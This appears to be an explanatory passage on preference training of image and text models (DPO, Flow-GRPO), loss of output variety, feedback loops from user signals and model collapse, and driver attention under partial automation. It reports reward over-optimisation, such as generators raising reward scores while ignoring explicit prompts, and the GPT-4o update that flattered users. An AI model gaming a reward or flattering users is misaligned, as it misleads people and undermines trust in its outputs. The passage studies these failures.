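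$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL term is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the trained generator's outputs. It grows as the generator comes to favour outputs that the reference model produced less often. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that drift. (In the formula for human choices, the same letter stood for a person's reliability.)

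Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution, which earlier work had already derived:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each output's old probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose half of a generator's lighthouse pictures are photographic and half are charcoal, and the photographic ones score 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio of photographic to charcoal pictures rises from 1 to $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so photographic pictures make up $2.72/3.72$, or 73%, of the output. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio rises to $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and photographic pictures make up more than 99.99% of the output.

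To see why from the objective, suppose charcoal pictures get a reward of 0 and photographic pictures get 1. With $\beta = 1$, staying at a 50–50 mix scores 0.5. Making only photographic pictures scores 0.31, which is the reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69. The best mix is 73% photographic and 27% charcoal, which scores 0.62. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for dropping charcoal altogether falls to 0.07, so there is little benefit to keeping it.

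A much smaller gap can have nearly the same effect. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 raters preferred the photographic lighthouse, the reward gap was 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the generator would make 60% of its pictures photographic, matching the share of raters who preferred them. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would make 98% of them photographic.

### Direct preference optimisation

The standard way to pursue this objective is to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. This requires several large networks and a steady supply of new outputs. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut by rearranging the solution:

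$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can easily calculate $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible output. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between their rewards, so it cancels out. The result is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model:

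1. The reference model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the better one.
2. Developers copy the reference model. They train the copy and leave the original unchanged.
3. For each answer, the program calculates how much more likely the copy is to write it than the original.
4. Training raises this ratio for chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

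$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Cai and colleagues' method for extending a driver's correction into the future uses almost the same loss, without the reference model.

At the start, both ratios are 1 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the copy predicts a 73% preference only once the chosen answer's ratio is 22,000 times the rejected one's. An answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so in a 200-word answer, a 5% shift per word is enough to produce that difference.

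Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the largest updates for pairs that the model being trained ranks in the wrong order. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard reinforcement learning, and matched or beat it on summaries and short dialogues. But DPO normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody judges the new kinds of output that appear as the model changes.

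### The version for diffusion models

A diffusion model has no such simple product, because many series of denoising steps can end in the same picture. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, therefore applies the preference loss to the whole path from noise to picture. In practice, the training program adds noise to both pictures in a pair, and the generator tries to predict that noise. The loss falls when the generator improves on the reference model's prediction by more for the chosen picture than for the rejected one.

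*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares several such methods on the generator SDXL. With prompts from Pick-a-Pic, Diffusion-DPO raised the average ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.76, while supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 0.58. The newer method named in the title reached 0.86, and people also preferred its pictures. Diffusion-DPO hardly changed a separate beauty score, so the size of the gain depends on how the pictures are scored.

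### Flow-GRPO

Flow-GRPO lets the generator learn from its own new pictures. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, set out how it works:

1. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt. A flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model, normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise. Flow-GRPO adds fresh randomness at each step, so that each step has a probability that training can change.
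2. A reward model scores each finished picture.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
4. Training makes the steps behind above-average pictures more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on how much each update can change.
5. A KL penalty can hold the generator near the reference model.

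If four lighthouse pictures score 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36, step 3 turns the scores into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores ten times closer together would give the same four numbers, so training pushes the generator towards the highest-scoring picture just as strongly when the pictures are nearly equal in quality.

This kind of training raises scores a great deal. Liu and colleagues found in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that it raised the reward of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.17 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mannering and colleagues report that most open image models on the LMArena leaderboard in 2026 have been through some form of preference training. Qwen-Image-2.0 also improved through comparisons within a group, and users' votes confirmed the gain, which is better evidence than a reward model's score.

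### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

A reward model only approximates what people want. Over-optimisation occurs when training raises its score without improving the outputs, or while making them worse.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in the image generator FLUX, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. GenEval tests whether a picture contains what the prompt specifies. Style range measures how many art styles the generator can produce on request. The last column shows the paper's remedy, D²-Align.

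| Measure | Original FLUX | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1, the training reward | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Style range | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |

The generator trained with Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward, but it followed prompts less well and lost three quarters of its style range. It drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. When prompted for a black-and-white picture, it produced one in its usual style instead. HPSv2.1 tends to give higher scores to smooth, glossy images, and in one case it gave a high score to an oily, over-worked picture generated from a prompt for minimalism.

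Checking the results with a second reward model, ImageReward, would not have revealed the problem, because it also scored the Flow-GRPO pictures slightly higher than the originals. Training on HPSv2.1 and CLIP together helped more: the GenEval score recovered to 0.636, though style range reached only 0.133.

A prompt for an unattractive face failed in a similar way, producing an attractive one. Mannering and colleagues adjusted the starting noise of the generator PixArt-α to raise the picture's HPSv2.1 score. Over 20 steps, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but predicted attractiveness also rose, from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the picture matched the prompt less well as its score increased. When they fine-tuned other generators on reward scores, the faces also became noticeably younger and more female.

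### Why outputs become alike

One cause lies in scoring each picture alone. If a group contains fifteen photographic lighthouses and one charcoal drawing, the drawing earns nothing for being different. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe what happens to the share $w_k$ of each style $k$ when training simply maximises reward:

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the style's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all outputs. A style's share grows as long as its average reward is above $\bar r$. If two styles start with equal shares and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring style's share reaches 73% at $t = 10$ and passes 99.99% at $t = 100$. Longer training without a penalty has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$.

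The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but it works poorly in practice. The program calculates it from pictures the generator currently makes, as Liu and colleagues point out, so once a style has disappeared from the samples, the penalty doesn't bring it back. The penalty is also weak in the early denoising steps, where it matters most. The first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variety between pictures, because those steps fix the layout and subject. Flow-GRPO's penalty is weak there because it divides by the amount of randomness in each step, which is largest early on.

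A reward model's bias toward one style is a separate cause of lost variety. Even an unbiased reward would narrow the outputs when $\beta$ is small, but a biased one also determines which style they converge on, which for HPSv2.1 is a glossy one.

The raters themselves may also favour what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, represent this as a bonus for text that a model finds likely before preference training:

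$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real quality and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. Dividing the bonus by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The solution already contains $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ once, so

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

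When two jokes are equally good, the more familiar one still gains share because of its familiarity. In an example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the familiar joke starts at 60% and the other at 40%. If $\beta = 1$, the exponent is 1.5 and the familiar joke's share rises to 65%. If $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6 and its share rises to 92%.

To test for the bonus, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of its size. The pairs matched only on correctness, so typical answers may also have been clearer. The estimate also uses average probability per word-piece, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Mannering and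 colleagues found no clear effect of familiarity for faces, so the bias may not extend to pictures.

Text models lose much of their variety before they are trained on comparisons between answers. Zhang and colleagues had versions of one model family, Tülu 3, from successive stages of training continue poems. They measured variety as 100% minus the average similarity of the continuations. It fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and then to 10.8% after DPO, which trains it on the comparisons.

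According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce the variety of a model's output, depending on the model and the data, and some models start out more varied than the texts they should match.

### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each answer 100 open-ended requests, 50 times per request. They used software to convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then compared the answers on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

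Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity. Comparing them with answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, therefore makes 0.8 look more extreme than it is. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a closer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used answers that address the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appears.

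The most quoted example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but dropped them because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. The models are clearly repetitive, but the two studies don't show whether they are more repetitive than people given the same request.

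Jiang and colleagues also found a weakness in reward models. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with reward models' scores. The scores correlated less strongly with the averages when the answers were of similar quality. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, since correlations usually shrink when quality varies less. But training will still favour one of two equally good answers if the reward model scores it higher.

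### Remedies for image generators

*DiverseGRPO* changes the reward to favor rare pictures. It sorts the pictures for each prompt into groups that look alike, and gives each picture a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of pictures and $n$ is the size of its group. A lone charcoal drawing among 16 pictures gets a bonus of 4, and each of the 15 photographic ones gets about 1.03. The method also keeps the generator close to the reference model, but only in the first few denoising steps. In one run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the bonus kept the generator producing such views.

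In three comparisons with Flow-GRPO, variety rose by 14% to 19%, and automatic quality scores stayed level or improved slightly. The drawback is mainly extra computing. But Liu, Huang and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty because the penalty slowed the gains in quality. The comparisons therefore show an improvement over a generator that had already lost variety, and don't show how much of the original variety survived.

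D²-Align corrects a bias in the reward model. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score that the reward model, HPSv2.1, gave a glossy picture. Because hand-picked words are too crude a correction, their program learns a shift in the numbers that represent the prompt, while the generator stays fixed. It then trains the generator on the resulting scores.

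With D²-Align, FLUX kept a little over half of Flow-GRPO's gain in reward. It followed prompts slightly less well than the original FLUX but far better than the Flow-GRPO version, and it did best in a user study. Its range of styles was wider than even the original's. The team measured this range on its own benchmark, whose prompts specify styles, so a model can score well by following instructions. The result doesn't show that the generator produces varied pictures when the prompt leaves the style open.

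DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, makes three changes to group training:

- It generates twice as many pictures as it needs and learns from a cluster that look alike, which removes the outliers with extreme scores.
- It adds random noise to the prompt's numerical form during training.
- It gives each picture a bonus for differing from the rest of its group.

The bonus has a cap because noisy, poor pictures could otherwise earn a large reward just for being unusual, which would be another form of over-optimisation. The table compares methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore as the reward. CADS leaves the generator unchanged and varies only how it produces pictures.

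| Method | Reward | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| CADS | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Group training | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Group training with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 |

DRIFT did best among the trained versions on both measures, but it kept only 73% of the original variety. By a stricter measure, DRIFT still covered 17% of the original generator's range, and ordinary group training covered 7%. CADS gained variety with a small loss in reward, but it had none of the benefits of preference training.

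Liu and colleagues used PickScore both to train the generator and to grade it, so a reward of 0.91 doesn't show that people like the pictures more. DRIFT also needs extra computing to make and compare more pictures, and weighting the variety bonus too heavily slows the gains in reward.

### Remedies for text

Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The idea is that a narrowed model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but gives something closer to the range it originally learned when asked for several.

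Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by asking for a story that begins "Without a goodbye". Three ordinary requests produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes from a shared home. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's abrupt email, the last star going out, and music stopping in a club. Across poems, stories and jokes, automatic measures of variety rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times their usual level. After DPO, the Tülu model showed 24% of the base model's variety with ordinary requests and about two thirds with Verbalized Sampling.

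People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| Five at once | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| Five with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities as well made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

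The basic method lowers quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, and asking for too many answers at once lowers it further. Versions that add step-by-step reasoning or several rounds of requests improved quality in larger models. However, an AI model graded the quality, and the human raters judged only variety.

Rewording the prompt also helps. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of variety more than tripled. Among the answers that a model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and more of the answers were impossible to classify. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

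Prompting is easy and available to everyone, but it relies on the variety the model still has. Developers can protect that variety during training by changing which answers count as good examples. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours answers that are rare as well as good, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness.

### When narrowing is what people want

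The training is meant to remove some variety. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but shouldn't repeat in half its answers. A coding assistant should likewise write like the better programmers in its training data, even if good code is rare there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful answers.

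The same can be true of taste. Suppose that 60% of users want a photographic lighthouse, 40% want charcoal, and the generator shows each person one picture without knowing which they prefer. If it always makes photographic pictures, it pleases 60% of them. If it makes 60% photographic and 40% charcoal, it pleases only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. Variety pleases slightly fewer users on average, but always choosing the majority style disappoints the same 40% every time. Showing each person two pictures, one in each style, would give everyone one they like, but only if the generator can still make charcoal pictures.

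The harm from this narrowing depends largely on whether users can undo it. A photographic default does little harm if typing "charcoal drawing" still produces a charcoal drawing. But when a generator returns its house style to someone who asked for black and white, or an attractive face to someone who asked for an unattractive one, it is ignoring an explicit request. Repeating one open prompt can't distinguish a harmless default from this failure, so developers also need to test prompts that ask for unusual results.

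## Learning from users, and from the system's own output, over many rounds

Developers can keep collecting judgements after they release a creative or conversational tool, because users leave signs of what they liked. The next version can learn from these signs. Users then react to that version, so the effect of a misread sign can grow from one round to the next.

### What users' signals mean

| Signal | Likely meaning | Another explanation |
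|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The answer was good | The answer was flattering |
| Asking for a new picture | The first one was wrong | The user wanted more to choose from |
| Editing a draft | The edited version is better | The user fixed only the worst part |
| Saving one picture of four | The user liked it | It was the least bad |
| Rephrasing a request | The answer missed the point | The request was unclear |

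Ratings are the easiest signal to collect, but a high rating can mean that a response pleased the user without serving them well. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart. Users give a heart to only about one message in 1,000, often to end a conversation warmly. When the team gave predicted hearts a large weight alongside helpfulness and safety, the chatbot received 28% more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Over-optimisation also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give them hearts.

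Users' follow-up messages can explain what was wrong with an answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Little of it was praise, and some of the praise was for answers that went along with improper requests. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite criticised answers to address the complaints, then trained a model on the rewrites. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

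Edits contain the most information. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses each edit as an example to copy, as a preference comparison, and as a cost that grows with the amount of text changed. Suppose a user corrects the date in a dull email and sends it. Copying the corrected email teaches the model to get the date right but also to write dully. The comparison teaches only that the corrected email is better than the draft, and the low cost wrongly suggests that the draft was nearly perfect. In tests with simulated users, combining the three uses worked better than relying on one.

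### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

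The update changed several things, including memory and how recent the training data was, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery.

A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on the reward from users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the flattering answer once the ratings have more than a quarter of the total weight. OpenAI did not give its real weights or separate the effects of the changes, and it called its explanation an early assessment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

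Before release, the update generally did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same signal it had added to the training, so the trial was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval. No test before release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off.

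Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to users' long-term satisfaction.

Later research supports the idea that ratings favour flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with either a flattering chatbot or a critical one. Those who used the flattering chatbot were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship afterwards. Across the experiments, people rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison,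 so some of that gap may reflect a dislike of criticism.

### Personal profiles

OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities because "a single default can't capture every preference". Image tools can go further by learning each user's taste. Midjourney, for example, builds a profile from a person's choices between pictures and uses it to adjust the style of new images.

A few choices may be enough to learn a simple preference. In the earlier example, 60% of users wanted a photographic lighthouse and 40% wanted charcoal, so a single default pleased at most 60%. If each user picks their preferred style in 75% of comparisons, a profile based on the majority of five choices would be right for about 90% of users.

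Real taste has many more dimensions, so learning a separate reward for each person, as in the Pick-a-Pic study, takes many more choices. Misra and colleagues' method needs less data from each user. It trains several versions of a writing assistant, tracks how much a user edits the drafts from each, and increasingly uses the version whose drafts need the least editing. It can adapt to a new user without retraining, but only by choosing among the versions it already has.

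Profiles can also treat a passing need as a lasting taste. Someone who makes 50 bright posters for a children's party may find the same colours in their next project, much as the Porsche system stored accidental pedal presses. A profile also narrows the pictures a user sees, so their later choices may seem to confirm it. In chat, a profile could learn that a user enjoys flattery. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

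Profiles therefore make most sense for style, where the main goal is to please the user, and when users can turn them off. The evidence for them is still limited, because predicting someone's choices or reducing a simulated user's edits doesn't show that real people will be happier with the tool after a year.

### Training on a model's own output

People publish AI-made text and pictures, and developers collect some of them to train later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline "model collapse". Rare kinds of output disappear first. Later, the outputs become much less varied and bear little resemblance to the original data.

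This can happen even if each model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is a charcoal drawing, and each new model learns from 1,000 pictures made by the previous model. The chance that a given set contains no charcoal drawing is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no charcoal drawings to learn from, and the style is gone unless someone adds it again. Real models also make copying errors, which later models can inherit.

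Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on real articles, then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by the one before it. The first model had a perplexity of 34, where a higher number means the model predicts real text less well. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later models were trained without any of the original text. When each round included a random 10% of that text, performance fell only slightly.

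In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that discarding the old data is unrealistic because training collections usually grow. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors rose with every round when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The amount of data did not explain the difference, since equally large sets made up only of generated stories still led to a decline.

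They also studied a simple mathematical model in which replacing the data adds the same amount of error each round. If the data accumulates instead, round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much. After ten rounds, the total is 10 units with replacement and

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 1.55$$

with accumulation, and it never exceeds 1.65 however many rounds follow.

Keeping the original data limits the damage but may not prevent it. A model that made pictures of faces still lost details such as glasses even when its data accumulated, and its errors rose slowly. The original children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment didn't test whether human writing keeps its variety. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating too much generated data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective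 on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews another remedy, adding new real data in every round.

### When users select the output

People publish only some of what a model makes. A Midjourney user typically gets four pictures and enlarges one, and the public dataset JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues showed in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) that retraining on such choices works like preference training, although nobody builds a reward model.

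Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of photographic and charcoal lighthouses. Users see random pairs and keep one picture from each. When the styles differ, they keep the photographic one 60% of the time. The next model learns only from the pictures they kept. If $p$ is the photographic share, a pair is all photographic with probability $p^2$ and mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the next share is

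$$p' = p^2 + 0.6 \times 2p(1-p) = 1.2p - 0.2p^2$$

The share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 60% after two and 89% after ten. The small advantage compounds because each round starts from the previous round's winners. The users' taste hasn't changed, and they still choose charcoal in 40% of mixed pairs.

Including original pictures, half of them in each style, in every round's training data can hold down the photographic share. The table gives the resulting share.

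| Round | No originals | 10% originals | 50% originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 89.0% | 75.4% | 54.9% |
| Eventually | 100% | 79.4% | 55.0% |

Even 10% keeps charcoal from disappearing, but only a much larger proportion keeps the styles nearly equal.

The narrowing is faster when users choose from more pictures. When they choose from four at a time, with the same strength of preference, photographic pictures make up 57.5% of the output after one round. Ferbach and colleagues proved that when users choose from a very large number of pictures, $t$ rounds have the same effect as preference training with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds therefore correspond to $\beta = 0.1$, which produced 98% photographic pictures in the earlier example of training against a reward.

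They also tested selection on a generator of small pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. When software favoured aeroplanes, the generator was making almost nothing else within ten rounds. In a separate test that favoured easily recognised pictures, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose when two thirds of the data was real.

Users' tastes may also move towards what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled this by moving a simulated user's preference slightly towards the generator's average output after each round. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead. When 90% of the training data was real, the classes stayed close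 to equal with either initial preference.

The simulated preference moved by only 1% per round, so the initial preference probably had the most influence on the result. Even so, the experiment suggests that users' approval is weak evidence that a model has settled on the right style, because they might have come to approve of a different one.

Wei and colleagues also found that the choice of real data matters. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. A mix of real pictures chosen for this purpose succeeded when it made up only a third of the data, while an even mix failed at half. Malicious selection is harder to counter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against it.

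### AI raters in place of people

Developers can also have an AI model judge the outputs, which saves people's time and avoids trying every version on the public. Han and colleagues used their model of heart reactions to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in live tests. But the developers had not trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation might be weaker for versions that had learned to exploit the scoring model.

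An AI rater can miss what a user wanted if it has only the original request. Liu and colleagues compared new answers that took account of a user's complaint with answers from the same model that ignored it. When the AI rater wasn't shown the complaint, it preferred the answers that ignored it 81% of the time. When it was shown the complaint, it was almost evenly split. AI models can also fail to recognise complaints. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in a conversation, it found only 36% of those that contained feedback.

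Other biases are harder to notice. In another of Ferbach and colleagues' tests, an image classifier favoured pictures it could identify with confidence, whatever they depicted. Because some classes are easier to identify, the generator gradually made more pictures of those. Chatbots may also be poor judges of flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, chatbots endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of cases where Reddit users had judged it wrong. It is safer to use AI judges for narrow questions. The same researchers used an AI model to label whether each answer endorsed the user's action, after checking its labels against people's.

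Developers differ widely in how much human input they keep. NVIDIA has people label a share of its driving clips, while for Qwen-Image-2.0 people do the final check of new data. The safe proportion depends on how biased the AI rater is and how many rounds follow, so no single figure is safe in general.

In the lighthouse example, suppose that people have no overall preference but an AI rater picks the photographic picture in 60% of mixed pairs. After ten rounds, 89% of the pictures are photographic. If people judge half the pairs, the combined preference falls to 55% and the share of photographic pictures rises more slowly, reaching 73% after ten rounds, but it still continues towards 100%. Including original pictures in the training data stops the share short of 100%.

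## What long use does to the people who teach

The people who teach an AI system also change as they work with it. Drivers get used to rarely having to take over from the car, and writers who rely on a chatbot may start to have similar ideas. These changes affect the demonstrations, corrections and ratings that developers collect next. Few studies of these changes have followed the same people for more than a month.

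### Fewer takeovers and less practice

Suppose someone drives 10,000 miles a year in a car that needs a takeover every 10 miles. They correct it 1,000 times a year, or about every 20 minutes at an average of 30 miles per hour. If the system improves to one takeover every 10,000 miles, the same driver corrects it once a year on average. If takeovers happen at random, about 37% of years will pass without any.

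As takeovers become rarer, drivers get less practice and provide less data. The developer can replace the data by adding cars, but this doesn't give any individual driver more practice. Collecting the 11,162 takeovers in Ren and colleagues' dataset would take about 112,000 miles of driving at one takeover every 10 miles, and 112 million miles at one every 10,000. Ten thousand cars could cover the longer distance in just over a year.

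The remaining takeovers are also harder to interpret. Suppose the driver takes over another 50 times a year for reasons such as stopping for petrol. Faults cause 95% of this driver's takeovers at first (1,000 of 1,050), but only 2% after the system improves (1 of 51). A developer who treats every takeover as a correction would then learn mostly from takeovers that had nothing to do with faults.

Fewer takeovers are also a benefit, since a car that needs correcting every 20 minutes is tiring to supervise. But a Level 2 car still needs someone to watch the road.

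### Attention over a month of driving

The best-known field studies come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied people using Pilot Assist, Volvo's system for steering and speed control, in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as they were at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

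That result came from only ten Pilot Assist drivers, so *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed their data as group A and added two more groups, for a total of 29 people. Each participant used a Volvo S90 as their own car for four weeks. Analysts watched video of their motorway driving and recorded when they ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or operated the car's controls and screens. The table gives the share of driving time spent on such activities.

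| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

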